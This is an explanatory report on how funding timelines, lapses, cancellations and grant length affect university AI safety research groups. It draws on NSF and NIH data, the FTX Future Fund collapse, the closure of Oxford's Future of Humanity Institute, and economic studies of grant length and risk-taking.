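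If the agency starts to pay for each new grant up front, it still owes $60 million on its old grants in the first year, which leaves $30 million for new ones. But each new grant now costs $600,000 that year instead of $200,000, so the agency can make only 50.

| Year after the switch | Owed on old grants | Left for new grants | New grants | Groups with a grant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | $60 million | $30 million | 150 | 450 |
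| 1 | $60 million | $30 million | 50 | 350 |
| 2 | $30 million | $60 million | 100 | 300 |
| 3 | $0 | $90 million | 150 | 300 |
| 4 | $0 | $90 million | 150 | 400 |
| 5 | $0 | $90 million | 150 | 450 |

The number of new grants returns to normal in the third year, but by then the agency has made 150 fewer than usual, a full year's worth. The number of groups with a grant doesn't recover until the fifth year. If the number of applicants stays the same, a new professor who applies in the first year has a third of the usual chance of getting a grant.

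An agency can also pay off its existing grants early. In the example, the remaining instalments on all the old grants total $90 million, the whole budget for the year, so the agency would make no new grants.

Something similar but less extreme happened at NSF in fiscal 2025. NSF spent its budget of about $8.2 billion, but the planned budgets of its new awards totaled only about $6 billion, more than a quarter below the previous year. Ross attributes part of the difference to NSF paying existing grants early. Up-front funding therefore explains more of the fall in 2025, when NSF spent its money, than of the further fall in 2026, when much of the money was still unspent near the end of the year.

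Medical research has had the same experience. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) committed its whole budget in fiscal 2025 and 2026 but made fewer awards each year, according to *Tracking Two Years of Change in NIH Funding* (2026) from the AAMC, which represents American medical schools. The time from application to award also rose. The AAMC's *Multiyear Funding of NIH Research Grants* (2026) reports that by mid-May 2026 NIH had used up-front funding for 601 research grants worth $402 million, or about $670,000 each. Up-front funding may explain only part of the fall in awards, because NIH made other changes in these years.

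### The same proposal by both routes

In this example, a PI sends the same proposal to a philanthropy and to NSF on 1 January, asking each to fund one postdoc for two years. The table assumes that both funders have an open call, that both say yes, and that one month passes after the funder's last decision while the university accepts the award and opens an account and the philanthropy does its legal checks. The last column treats the 395 days as the time until NSF issues the award.

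| Step | Philanthropy, at the 2025 targets | NSF, at its six-month goal | NSF, at one university's 395 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal sent | 1 January | 1 January | 1 January |
| First answer | 15 January | None before the decision | None before the decision |
| Decision | 1 March | 1 July | Unknown |
| NSF issues the award | Not applicable | 1 August | 31 January, next year |
| University can issue a contract | 1 April | 1 September | Early March, next year |

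The PI's preferred candidate will finish a PhD in June and has an offer from an AI company that expires on 15 April. With the philanthropic grant, the PI can tell the candidate on 1 March that the funder has approved the money, subject to legal checks. The university can issue a two-year contract on 1 April, and the candidate can start in July. But if the funder takes one month longer than its target, the contract will not be ready until 1 May, and the candidate will have to turn down the company before the approval is final.

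On 15 April, the PI can tell the candidate only that the NSF proposal is under review. The proposal is also unlikely to be funded. NSF evaluated 43,532 proposals in fiscal 2025 and made about 8,650 awards, or roughly one for every five proposals. Even if the proposal succeeds at NSF's target speed, the candidate will go two months without pay between June and September. At the slower speed, the gap is eight months.

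New professors also often have to apply to NSF more than once. In 2020, only 36% of PIs new to NSF won their first award on their first attempt. At the 2025 average review time, a PI who submits a revised proposal on the day of a rejection waits 13 months in total for the two decisions.

Slow decisions can make contracts shorter than the grants that eventually pay for them, because a PI with other money can offer the candidate a shorter contract while waiting. For example, a group might have enough savings to pay a postdoc for a year. The PI can then offer a one-year post from July, with an extension if NSF makes the award, even though the proposal asks for two years of salary.

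The university can also take some of the risk. Federal rules generally let it charge a grant for costs incurred up to 90 days before the award, but it has to cover those costs itself if the award never comes. A department might accept that risk once a programme officer has recommended the grant, but is much less likely to in April, when nobody has made a decision.

The wait also determines when a PI has to apply for the next grant. To avoid a gap after a two-year grant, the PI would have to apply about three months before it ends at the philanthropic speed, eight months before at NSF's target speed, and 14 months before at the slowest speed in the table. At the slowest speed, the PI would have to apply ten months into the current grant. A postdoc who arrived four months after the grant began would have been working for only six months by then, and might have no results to include in the application.

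### What speed costs

NSF scrutinizes proposals more closely and explains its decisions more fully. In fiscal 2025 it collected 197,242 reviews, about 4.5 per proposal. A rejected applicant receives the reviews and an explanation, can ask NSF to reconsider, and can submit a substantially revised proposal. Several independent readers are more likely than one or two to notice that an experiment can't answer its question or has already been done, so the reviews can improve the research even when NSF doesn't fund it.

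A typical Coefficient Giving grant depends mainly on the investigator and the person who approves it. They may consult outside experts, and they may know AI safety better than a general computing panel would. Cobb reports that NSF struggles to find qualified reviewers for small research communities and fast-moving technologies. AI safety is a small field and a fast-moving one. But if the two people deciding on a Coefficient Giving grant share a mistaken view about which research is promising, fewer others are in a position to correct it. Coefficient Giving also expects to turn down many good proposals so that it can concentrate on its most important bets. A professor whose topic falls out of favour may have few other philanthropies to ask.

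A quick decision on a $100,000 grant to test an idea risks little, and the time lost to a slow decision might do more harm than funding a bad project. A mistake on a $10 million grant to start an institute could waste more money and leave more staff looking for work. Funding the institute in stages limits the damage, but it means the first people hired get short contracts.

The main advantage of federal funding, the slower route, used to be its predictability. From fiscal 2021 to 2024, NSF's average decision time stayed between 5.60 and 5.87 months, and universities could plan hiring and PhD admissions around its usual cycle. By 5 July in those years, NSF had made about half of the year's awards. In fiscal 2026 it had made 2,179 by that date, about a third of the 6,200 it had made by mid-September. Many PIs therefore learned whether they had money only after the spring, which is when departments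 admit PhD students and many postdocs choose their next job.

Philanthropic money is unpredictable in a different way, because applicants have little control over when a grantmaker starts work on their application or whether a suitable call will be open when their current grant ends. Once that work starts, the decision may come quickly. A group that can apply to both philanthropies and federal agencies is safer than one that relies on either alone, provided it starts the federal application early enough for the slower decision to arrive in time.

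## What happens to a group when its funding lapses?

A group usually starts to shrink before its grant runs out. Staff with expiring contracts look for other jobs while the next proposal is under review, and some leave before the funder approves it. The best measurements come from American medical research, where delays of a few months in renewing a grant pushed some staff out of paid work in the US, and the effects lasted at least five years.

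Funding can also end permanently. A major donor to AI safety research has gone bankrupt, a university has closed a well-known institute in the field, and since 2025 the US government has cancelled many research grants before their end dates.

### A lapse month by month

Suppose one NSF grant pays all the soft-money salaries in the example group (a professor, a research scientist, two postdocs and three PhD students), and it ends on 31 August. The PI applies for the next grant on 1 January, which is just early enough if NSF meets its targets. But NSF takes 395 days, the average for successful proposals at one university, and the group can't use the new money until early March of the following year, six months after the old grant ended.

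| Date | Left on the grant if everyone stays | Runway | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 January | $457,000 | 8 months | The PI applies for the next grant |
| 1 April | $305,000 | 5 months | The PI stops hiring |
| 1 July | $127,000 | 2 months | The university sends notice to the research scientist and both postdocs |
| 1 September | $0 | None | Their jobs end, and the students move into teaching |
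| Early March | New award | Depends on the award | The PI starts to recruit |

The hiring freeze comes early because the PI could offer a postdoc starting on 1 April only a five-month contract. If one of the current postdocs leaves at the end of March, the PI doesn't look for a replacement, which saves about $43,000 by the end of August. With a no-cost extension, the PI could use that money to pay the other postdoc until the end of January. The PI could also give up $52,000 of summer pay, enough to keep the research scientist for four more months. Neither measure covers the whole gap, and the remaining postdoc has two people's work to do.

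By July the university has to give notice, because it has no source of funding for September salaries. Keeping the research scientist and both postdocs for the six months would cost $182,000, even if the department finds teaching work for all three students. A university that expects the award to arrive may lend the group some of this money.

A funding gap still affects the group after a new grant starts. The PI has to advertise, interview and wait for the chosen candidate to finish a PhD or leave another job. If a two-year grant starts in March, the new postdoc might not arrive until September. A six-month funding gap would then leave the group without postdocs for a year, and the new postdoc would get a contract of at most 18 months.

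New hires lack the skills of the people they replace. A departing research scientist may have been the only person who could run the group's model-training software, or who remembered which experiments had failed and why. Reviewers may ask for another experiment after the postdoc who ran the original ones has left for another job. PhD students lose the person who answered their daily questions, and a student who spends a term teaching has less time to work out the answers alone.

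### Why people leave before the money ends

A researcher who waits for the funder's decision may not have enough time to find another job. If a search takes four months, a postdoc whose contract ends on 31 August has to start looking by 1 May, two months before NSF's target date for a decision. The postdoc may then receive an offer in June and have two weeks to accept it, while the PI can't promise to extend the contract.

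A postdoc with another job offer can be sensible to leave even when the grant will probably come through. Suppose the postdoc puts the chance of the money arriving in time at 70%, and expects to be out of work for four months if it doesn't. Staying then has an expected cost of 0.3 × 4 = 1.2 months' pay, or $8,000 on an $80,000 salary. A postdoc who likes the two jobs about equally is better off taking the new one. Someone with children or a visa that depends on the job may want much better odds than 70% to stay.

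Each departure can make the next more likely. The most employable researchers tend to get offers first, and when they leave, the group has fewer results to put in its proposal and fewer people to do the work. If the PI warns staff early, they have time to look for jobs, but some may leave needlessly if funding then comes through. Staying optimistic until July may keep the group together, but it risks leaving people with two months to find a job.

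Some employers don't give the PI this choice. Staudt and colleagues interviewed six medical researchers whose grants NIH had renewed late, and one described a union contract that required six months' warning to staff if the next grant was not secure. In the example, the PI would have to warn them by the end of February, four months before NSF's earliest likely answer. Another PI lost a technician who had found a new job by the time the money arrived. Some PIs tried to avoid having to let people go by hiring postdocs and students whose time in the group would end around when the grant did. This spares people a sudden job loss, but several experienced people then leave at once.

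All six PIs interviewed described constant worry about funding gaps, even in years when they had no renewal due. The interviews show how early departures happen but not how common they are, since the PIs were few and were chosen because their renewals were late.

### What a late renewal does to spending

Payment records show the months around a gap more precisely. *Science, interrupted* (Tham, 2023) combined NIH grant data with monthly payments by 31 American universities. It followed R01s, NIH's standard research grants, which usually last four or five years and which PIs can apply to renew. Every grant in the sample was renewed in the fiscal year it expired, but for a little over a fifth of them, the new money started more than 30 days after the old grant ended. Tham compared the labs that had these delays with labs whose renewals started on time.

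The comparison separated PIs with one R01 from PIs with several. PIs with one had 72 late renewals and 284 on-time ones. At the lowest point, the labs with late renewals spent 96% less than those with on-time renewals. In the month after the old grant expired, they paid 87% fewer people from their NIH grants. Their spending took about nine months to catch up, and they spent 52% less in total over the 16 months starting three months before expiry.

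PIs with several R01s kept their total spending fairly steady when one expired. The number of people they paid fell by 22% in the following month, much less than for PIs with only one R01, probably because they could move salaries to their other grants.

The 87% figure does not show how many people lost their jobs, because Tham could not see payments from universities' own funds, which might have kept some people employed. A year later, postdocs from labs whose only R01 had lapsed were still 13 percentage points less likely to be paid from any grant than postdocs in labs with on-time renewals. The difference was 6 points for graduate students and 5 for research staff. A university administrator told Tham that internal money was harder to get for staff than for essential costs such as live animals. If money ran short, students might teach or find another supervisor, while postdocs would have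 to find new jobs.

Spending in the two groups of labs began to diverge about three months before the old grants expired. Tham thinks most of this gap came from labs with on-time renewals, which could spend some of their new money up to 90 days in advance, while labs still waiting for a decision could not. Early departures could produce the same pattern, so it is unclear from the records how many people left early.

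A PI can't rely on a no-cost extension to cover every gap. Tham found that grants that had run for six years were more likely to be renewed late. These were probably five-year grants that had already used a one-year extension, so their PIs couldn't request another.

Tham found no clear change in the number of papers that labs published after a funding gap, or in how often other researchers cited them. PIs may have used the time to write up old results. Universities may also have covered some costs, or the damage may have been spread over several later years and been too small in each to detect. A PI may keep publishing through a gap, but publication and citation counts don't measure whether the lab's postdocs kept their careers.

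### What happened to the people

Staudt and colleagues, including Tham, studied this question using R01s that had expired and were renewed. They used payroll data from 33 research universities to find everyone the PIs had paid from NIH grants in the year before expiry, then linked these people to confidential US tax and unemployment-insurance records for 2005 to 2018. The main sample was about 4,200 people in 600 labs with one R01. Another 13,500 people worked in 1,200 labs with several R01s.

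The researchers again defined a late renewal as a gap of more than 30 days. Half of the gaps were shorter than 88 days. To estimate the effect of the delay, they measured how employment changed among people in labs with late renewals after the old grant expired, then subtracted the change among people in labs with on-time renewals whose grants expired in the same year. This method, called difference-in-differences, assumes that employment in the two groups would have changed in the same way if every renewal had been on time.

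The assumption is plausible here. Employment in the two groups moved similarly before the grants expired. Labs with late renewals also did not seem weaker, since they had published about 12 papers a year, compared with nine in the other labs. NIH tends to pay late when an application needs a second attempt, but the results barely changed when the researchers adjusted for the number of attempts. However, they did not have the reviewers' scores, which would have been a better measure of quality.

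A late renewal raised the share of lab members not working in the US by an average of 3 percentage points over five years. People count as not working in the US if they have no recorded earnings there. Staudt and colleagues also describe the effect as an increase of almost 40%, which is relative to the rise that occurs even when a grant is renewed on time. In the comparison group, the share rose from 4.2% in the year before expiry to 12.3% five years after, and 3 points is 37% of that 8.1-point rise. The standard error implies a 95% confidence interval from about 0.7 to 5.3 points, so the direction of the effect is much clearer than its size.

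The burden fell mainly on people without permanent posts.

| People in labs with one R01 | Increase in the share not working in the US | Change in earnings for those with US jobs throughout |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 3.0 points | −20% |
| Postdocs and graduate students | 6.1 points | −20% |
| Other staff, including research scientists and technicians | 2.6 points | −34% |
| Faculty | No clear effect | No clear effect |

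Employment barely changed for people in labs with several R01s. This makes it less likely that a hidden difference between labs, rather than the money, explains the results, because such a difference should have affected people in both kinds of lab.

The researchers looked for the missing workers in the 2020 census. About half of the additional people without US jobs were absent from it, including 70% of the additional postdocs and students, which suggests that they had moved abroad. The researchers also searched PubMed, a database of medical and life-science papers. People who published nothing in a given year made up 87% of the increase in those without US jobs, and 96% of the increase among postdocs and students. Most therefore seem to have stopped producing research rather than continued it abroad, although PubMed would miss anyone who moved to a distant field.

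Those who stayed in American jobs earned about 15% less in the first year after expiry and 38% less by the fifth. These estimates leave out anyone with a year of no US earnings, so they could be too high or too low, depending on who dropped out. People who kept working were more likely to start new university jobs but no more likely to start new industry ones. Many seem to have moved to another temporary research post instead of a better-paid job in a company.

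The delay also led some people to leave universities sooner than they otherwise would have. The chance of working at an American university fell by 5 percentage points at first, but after two years the comparison group was no more likely to work at one. The drop in the chance of working anywhere in the United States persisted.

Short delays did as much harm as long ones. Gaps of 30 to 90 days raised the share of people without US jobs by 4.5 percentage points, and longer gaps raised it by 1.1. The labs with one R01 had only 182 late renewals between them, and the difference is small enough to be chance, so it doesn't show that long gaps are safer. But the result suggests that a gap of two or three months is long enough for people to leave.

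The study probably understates the total harm from funding trouble. It leaves out grants that NIH never renewed, although only about a fifth of renewal applications succeed in a given year. It also misses people who left a lab because they were worried about funding that then arrived on time, since their labs are in the comparison group.

### How far the results apply to AI safety groups

No one has done a similar study of computer science or AI safety. Postdocs and research scientists are probably most at risk there too, because the employment arrangements are similar. A group with one main funder resembles a medical lab with one R01 grant. Two grants from different funders should protect a group better than two from the same funder, which could end both if its priorities changed.

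AI safety groups may have gaps more often because their grants are shorter. Suppose every grant is renewed, but each renewal has the 20% chance of delay found among R01s. Over ten years, a group on five-year grants has two renewals and a 36% chance of at least one gap. A group on two-year grants has five renewals and a 67% chance. AI safety groups also tend to have higher payrolls. The median lab with one R01 in Tham's study spent $13,900 a month on pay, about a quarter of the example group's soft-money payroll, so a university could have covered a gap there for much less.

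The results are a weaker guide to where AI safety researchers would go, because a postdoc who can train and test language models may have an offer from a company that pays far more than the university. A funding gap left people in medical research out of work or in worse-paid jobs, but a similar gap could send AI researchers to industry. Their earnings might rise, and those who join a company's safety team would continue similar research. The university group would still lose them, probably faster than a biology lab would lose its staff, because AI researchers can find new jobs sooner.

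Visa rules make a funding lapse harder for some foreign researchers. US universities can sponsor H-1B work visas outside the annual limit, while most companies have to enter a lottery. A foreign postdoc with a good industry offer might therefore have no legal way to start before the university job ends. In the medical sample, nearly all the foreign-born people who left US employment because of a late renewal also left the country, compared with about 30% of the US-born.

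### When the funder disappears

In November 2022, AI safety researchers lost a large new funder, the FTX Future Fund, within days. The fund was a philanthropy financed mainly by Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. It had opened that February and approved many grants within 72 hours. By June it had made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million, including 76 for AI worth about $20 million, according to an update from the FTX Future Fund (2022). One was $1.5 million for the mathematician Lionel Levine at Cornell, for his work with students and collaborators on the theory of AI alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend). That would have paid the example group's soft-money salaries for a little over two years.

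FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November, and the fund's staff resigned the same day, warning recipients that it would probably not honour its commitments. A jury later convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud. *Collapse of FTX deprives academics of grants, stokes fears of forced repayment* (Howcroft, 2023) reports that the fund had announced more than $13 million for university-linked projects. At least 20 researchers at leading universities were to receive over $100,000 each. These figures cover all fields, and there is no public total for how much of the money for university AI safety groups remained unpaid.

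Some people lost their grants before receiving the first payment. Korbinian Kettnaker had started a PhD in the philosophy of computer science at Cambridge that October, and the fund had promised him $158,000 for fees and living costs. His college gave him until 31 January to find other money. He could not, so he put his place on hold and left on 1 February, less than three months after the bankruptcy.

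Researchers who had already received money might have to return it. US bankruptcy law can require the return of payments made in the 90 days before a filing, and FTX had two years to bring claims. In February 2023 FTX asked recipients of certain payments to return them by the end of the month, though it did not mention the Future Fund specifically. A lawyer told Howcroft that about a dozen recipients of between $100,000 and $2 million had contacted him, none of whom had received a formal demand. One American student who had received more than $150,000 was trying to give it back. A PI in this position could not have safely spent the money on salaries.

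The obvious replacement was Open Philanthropy, which had no money invested in FTX. But many of the fund's recipients needed a new funder at once, and falling share prices had also reduced Open Philanthropy's available capital. It therefore paused most new commitments on AI risk and two related areas, hoping to resume in about a month, and expected to set a higher standard for grants afterwards. It kept its existing promises, and continued to consider urgent requests and to prevent damaging disruption at the main organisations it supported. Groups that already had an Open Philanthropy grant were therefore fairly safe, but any that needed a new grant that winter might have had to wait, even if they had never dealt with FTX.

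Open Philanthropy then invited applications from people the fund had left unpaid, and from people who had been paid but wanted to set the money aside for FTX's creditors. It later recorded that it had recommended a total of $753,162 to help individuals move to other work. That total excludes its support for organisations that FTX had funded.

Levine's group also received a research grant of $342,645 from Open Philanthropy, a little under a quarter of the FTX amount (*Cornell University AI Safety Research*). The difference between the two grants does not measure what the group lost, because Open Philanthropy does not describe its grant as a replacement and Cornell may have received some of the FTX money before the collapse.

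### When the university ends the posts

A willing donor can't keep a university group open if the university won't employ its staff. Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), founded by the philosopher Nick Bostrom in 2005, was one of the first university groups to study risks from advanced AI. In 2018 Open Philanthropy recommended up to about £13.4 million for FHI over three years, much of it on condition that the institute succeeded in hiring.

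According to FHI's closing statement, Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy stopped the institute from raising money or hiring in 2020. In late 2023 the faculty announced that it would not renew the remaining staff's contracts. FHI closed on 16 April 2024. Its leaders blamed growing administrative obstacles within the faculty. Oxford said the closure resulted from its regular reviews of how to organise research, and that it expected researchers elsewhere in the university to continue work in the field.

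A freeze on hiring and contract renewals can empty a group without any dismissals. If everyone has a three-year contract and the start dates are evenly spread, a third of the contracts expire each year, and the group has no staff left after three years. The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) lasted nearly four years after its freeze began. During that time its leaders could not turn to another donor, the usual remedy when funding lapses.

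Some of the work continued outside Oxford. FHI's AI governance programme had become an independent nonprofit, the Centre for the Governance of AI, in 2021, so it no longer needed the faculty's permission to hire. Other researchers moved to different universities or set up their own organisations. A nonprofit has to pay for the administration that a university provides, and it can't award PhDs, but it can use a donor's money to hire people without a university's approval.

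### When the government cancels the grant

A group gets much less warning when a grant is cancelled than when one expires. If an agency cancelled the example group's grant on 1 April, the runway would fall from five months to almost nothing, even with $305,000 unspent. Under the federal rules, the university can generally charge the grant for costs up to the cancellation and for earlier commitments it can't get out of. It has to find the rest of the staff's pay elsewhere or end their jobs.

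NSF began cancelling grants on a large scale in April 2025, and by that summer it had ended more than 1,500. Many supported education or efforts to bring under-represented groups into science, and some funded research on misinformation. NSF relied on a clause in the government's general grant rules that lets an agency end an award if it "no longer effectuates the program goals or agency priorities", even when the researcher has done nothing wrong. NSF wrote in its letters that the decisions were final and could not be appealed to the agency, so universities could only negotiate or go to court.

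Nobody appears to have published a count of AI safety projects among the cancelled grants. Technical work on making AI systems reliable was not a stated target, but a group could still lose its money because of a dispute between the government and its university. In May 2025 NSF cancelled most of its grants to Harvard, which hosts a project in NSF's AI safety programme. Harvard set aside $250 million of its own money to support affected research for a year. In September a federal judge ruled the cancellations unlawful.

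UCLA's researchers had a shorter gap. NSF suspended about 300 grants there, worth $108 million, at the end of July 2025, and a judge ordered the agency to restore them on 12 August. Most universities could keep paying everyone for two weeks if they expected to win in court. But in early August, a postdoc with another offer couldn't have known the suspension would be so brief.

Other researchers may not get their grants back as quickly. In August 2025 the US Supreme Court ruled, in a case about NIH grants, that challenges to cancellations probably belong in a specialised court for claims against the government. That court can award money but generally can't order an agency to restart a grant. Compensation a year or two later would repay a university that had kept its staff, but would do little for a group whose staff had already left.

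The government has also moved to make cancellation easier. An August 2025 executive order required the White House budget office to revise grant rules so that agencies could end awards for their own convenience. The office published a proposed rewrite in May 2026, according to the blog post *The Defense Held and the Building Emptied Anyway*. Under the proposal, senior political appointees would review many awards before agencies issued them and could overrule scientific reviewers.

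If agencies can cancel grants at will, the end date on a federal grant becomes a less reliable guide to how long a job will last. A university that gives a postdoc a three-year contract on a three-year award could owe up to two years of salary if the agency cancels after one year. It can avoid that risk by offering one-year contracts or adding a clause that ends the job when the grant ends, but either option leaves the postdoc with less security than the length of the grant suggests.

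## Do short grants change what research gets done?

Short grants probably steer researchers towards projects with quick and fairly certain results. Economic theory gives a clear reason to expect this, and biomedical scientists with long awards published more breakthroughs than similar scientists on ordinary grants, though those awards were also larger and more flexible. Two economists asked American professors about grant length by itself and found that it made little difference to their research plans. Nobody has measured the effect in AI safety, where some projects take years and others test models that companies soon replace.

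### Why a short grant favours familiar methods

In *Motivating Innovation* (2011), Manso modelled a worker who chooses between a familiar method and a new one in each of two periods. He was mainly interested in company managers, but research groups face the same choice.

Suppose a group can study deception in language models with a familiar method that yields one unit of useful results a year. A new method has a 30% chance of yielding three units a year and otherwise yields nothing. One year is enough to find out whether it works.

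With one year of funding, the new method yields 0.3 × 3 = 0.9 units on average, slightly less than the 1 unit from the familiar method. With two years, the group can keep the new method if it works and go back to the familiar one if it doesn't. The second year then yields 0.3 × 3 + 0.7 × 1 = 1.6 units on average. The two-year total is 2.5 units, compared with 2 for using the familiar method throughout.

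This advantage disappears if the funder stops paying after a failed first year. The group then can't go back to the familiar method, so the second year yields only 0.9 units and the total is 1.8, which is again less than the familiar method yields.

The same reasoning gives the lowest chance of success at which the new method is worth trying. If the new method's chance of success is q and the grant lasts n years, the familiar method yields n units. If the funder tolerates a failed first year, the new method yields 3q in the first year and 3q + (1 − q) in each later year. That total is more than n when q is above 1/(2n + 1). If the funder stops after a failure, the new method yields 3q × n, which is more than n only when q is above one-third, however long the grant is.

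| Years of funding | Chance of success needed if the funder continues after a failed first year | Chance needed if the funder stops |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 33% |
| 2 | 20% | 33% |
| 3 | 14% | 33% |
| 5 | 9% | 33% |

In this example, a five-year award that depends on good first-year results gives a group no more reason to try something new than a one-year grant does.

In Manso's full model, the funder can't see which method the worker chose or whether the worker did anything at all. If the funder rewards success in the first period, the worker uses the familiar method, because it is more likely to succeed at first. If the funder rewards failure, the worker can earn the reward by doing nothing. The best scheme for encouraging new methods therefore relies mostly on rewards for later success. It can pay more to someone who fails and then succeeds than to someone who succeeds and then fails.

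A series of short contracts can't reproduce this scheme, because each contract has to reward results from its own period. When the new method demands enough effort from the worker, no series of short contracts will get them to try it. Short contracts work as well as long ones if the funder only wants more of the familiar method. In the model, the threat of losing the job discourages idleness but also makes the familiar method more attractive.

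In *Is Pay-for-Performance Detrimental to Innovation?*, Ederer and Manso (2011) tested the idea in a laboratory, where participants ran a simulated business. Participants whose pay did not penalize early failure and rewarded later success explored more, and were more likely to discover a new strategy, than those on a fixed wage or ordinary performance pay. A short game is very different from a research career, but the participants did respond to the incentives as the theory predicts.

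A renewal that depends on early results works much like a reward for early success, although funders don't set researchers' pay in this way. Members of the same group can also have different amounts of time. A tenured professor with a five-year grant has time to recover from a failed first year. A postdoc on a two-year contract may have to apply for the next job after about a year, with only the first year's results to show. For the postdoc, the familiar method scores higher, 1 to 0.9, even though the new one would be better for the group. A longer grant changes the postdoc's choice only if the university also offers a longer contract, but Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI has advertised one-year jobs despite its history of five-year grants.

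### Scientists on long, flexible awards

Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso looked for the same pattern among leading American biomedical scientists in *Incentives and Creativity* (2011). The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a private philanthropy, appoints scientists who stay at their universities. At the time of the study, an appointment lasted five years and HHMI usually renewed it at least once. HHMI chose people rather than projects and let them change direction. A scientist who failed a review received money for about two more years while looking for other support. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) paid for a defined project for three to five years, and renewal depended heavily on the project's results.

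The study compared 73 scientists whom HHMI appointed between 1993 and 1995 with 393 scientists who had won prestigious early-career prizes and relied mainly on NIH grants. To make the groups more alike, the researchers estimated each scientist's chance of an HHMI appointment from their earlier record and gave more weight to prize winners with a higher estimated chance. They then compared how the two groups' output changed after the appointments.

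The HHMI scientists published 39% more papers than the comparison would predict, and nearly twice as many papers in the top 1% by citations. They also moved further from their earlier topics. But they also published about 35% more papers that were cited less than their own least-cited earlier work, after adjusting for the papers' age.

The increase in flops makes it less likely that HHMI simply picked scientists who were about to improve, since those scientists should have had fewer flops. But flops rose roughly in line with the total number of papers, so their share of output stayed about the same. The much faster increase in highly cited papers is stronger evidence that the scientists' work changed. Even that increase could partly reflect something HHMI's selectors noticed that didn't appear in the scientists' publication records.

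The study can't isolate the effect of length, because Azoulay and colleagues compared two whole funding systems. HHMI gave more money and more freedom along with more time, and its formal five-year term was no longer than the longest NIH grants. The two funders differed more in how they treated a disappointing first term. HHMI has since extended its term to seven years, arguing that stable support lets scientists take more risk, but its earlier results came from five-year terms.

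### What happens to risky work at renewal

A series of short grants would discourage risky projects less if funders were as willing to renew them as safe ones. Azoulay and Greenblatt (2025), in *Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?*, examined 103,164 funding periods of NIH's R01 grants between 1980 and 2015. They measured risk in four ways, using the papers each grant produced, and compared the riskiest tenth of grants with the safest tenth.

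| What counted as risky | Fall in the renewal rate | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme results, either breakthroughs or failures | 9.5 points | 20.5% |
| Work that challenged existing knowledge | 11.1 points | 24.4% |
| A move away from the PI's earlier research | 6.9 points | 15.2% |
| A topic unlike those of others in the field | 4.0 points | 9.5% |

These differences remained after adjustment for the characteristics of the PI, grant and university. They are still correlations, and reviewers may have been right to reject some of the riskier work. But when NIH renewed risky grants, patents cited the resulting papers more often than papers from safer renewals, which suggests that reviewers were too cautious. The penalty for risky work was larger for inexperienced PIs and in newer areas of research, and many AI safety groups have both disadvantages. However, NIH renewed grants on novel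 topics more often than others.

Projects on shorter grants face this penalty more often. Ten years of work needs one renewal on five-year grants and four on two-year grants. If reviewers applied the 20.5% penalty at every renewal, a risky project would be about 20% less likely than a safe one to last ten years on five-year grants, and 60% less likely on two-year grants, because 0.795 to the fourth power is 0.40. This may overstate the difference, since reviewers might forgive a lack of results more readily after two years than after five.

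### What professors would do with a longer grant

To separate the effect of a grant's length from that of its size, Myers and Tham asked professors about imaginary grants. Each professor considered a grant of $100,000 to $2 million lasting two to ten years, with the amount and length set at random. They could spend the money on any research but couldn't extend the grant. They then chose, from a list of five changes, the two most important ones the grant would allow them to make.

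The table shows how often they chose each change and how that share would differ between a three-year and a five-year grant, calculated from the study's estimates.

| Change | Share who chose it | Difference if the grant lasts five years instead of three |
|---|---|---|
| Expand ongoing projects | 61% | +0.9 points |
| Pursue riskier projects | 53% | +0.6 points |
| Work faster | 36% | −2.9 points |
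| Start projects less related to current work | 33% | +0.4 points |
| Improve accuracy or reliability | 17% | +0.9 points |

Only the fall in speed is statistically clear. With more time, professors felt less need to hurry, which suggests that some of the rush in research comes from competition for the next grant.

Lengthening a grant from three years to five raised tenured professors' interest in riskier work by about 5 points more than it raised untenured professors' interest. Myers and Tham suggest that untenured professors face a tenure decision too soon for a longer grant to matter. If so, a longer grant should matter even less to a postdoc whose contract ends before the grant does.

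The answers are only a rough guide to behaviour. Just 3.3% of the people who received the survey completed it, although they resembled those who didn't in funding and publications. Respondents described their intentions, with no money at stake. They also had to choose exactly two changes, so the results show shifts in priorities rather than in the amount or quality of research. And a professor with several grants may not do much differently if one of them is longer.

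Another survey found much more dissatisfaction with funders in general. Azoulay and Greenblatt report that 78% of scientists supported by Fast Grants, which funded COVID-19 research, said they would significantly change their research if funders' demands did not constrain them. Some wanted more ambitious research programmes, and others wanted to test ideas that their colleagues thought unlikely to work. The two surveys are compatible because a longer grant removes only one constraint, and scientists would still need reviewers to approve their topics.

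### How much money an extra year is worth

In a second experiment, Myers and Tham asked how much money professors would give up for more time. An imaginary donor offered either a grant of two to five years, with the amount stated, or one of six to ten years. The professors named the amount that would make the longer grant equally attractive. On average, they would accept $607,000 over eight years instead of $782,000 over 3.5 years, giving up $175,000 for another 4.5 years.

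Myers and Tham describe these choices with a formula:

value of a grant = α × A^γ × D^(1−γ)

A is the total amount and D is the number of years over which the professor can spend it. α varies between people but doesn't affect the trade-off between money and time. γ (gamma) is between 0 and 1, and a higher γ means money matters more relative to time. The estimates of γ were close to 0.8, so money counted nearly four times as much as time.

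If a grant gets slightly longer and slightly smaller, its value stays the same when

γ × (change in A)/A + (1−γ) × (change in D)/D = 0.

Rearranging this gives the amount a professor would give up per extra year:

(1−γ)/γ × A/D

The median US grant is $300,000 over three years, so A/D is $100,000. With γ at 0.8, the first part of the expression is 0.2/0.8, or one-quarter, so a very small extension is worth money at a rate of $25,000 a year. Each further month is worth slightly less, so a full extra year is worth $300,000 × (1 − (3/4)^0.25), or about $21,000.

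The study's average of about $50,000 is higher because its hypothetical grants were larger. A grant of $782,000 over 3.5 years provides about $223,000 a year, more than twice what the median grant provides. With γ at 0.8, an extra year on that grant is worth about $48,000. With the study's main estimate of γ, 0.767, it is worth about $57,000.

At the example group's costs, $21,000 pays for about ten weeks of a postdoc's time. A professor in this experiment would give up only that much for an extra year, but the year comes with no extra money. The original $300,000 would pay for one postdoc for a little under three years, whether the professor has three years to spend it or four, so the extra year gives the professor more choice about when to hire but doesn't add any months of employment. The $21,000 is therefore poor evidence about the value of a fourth year that comes with a salary.

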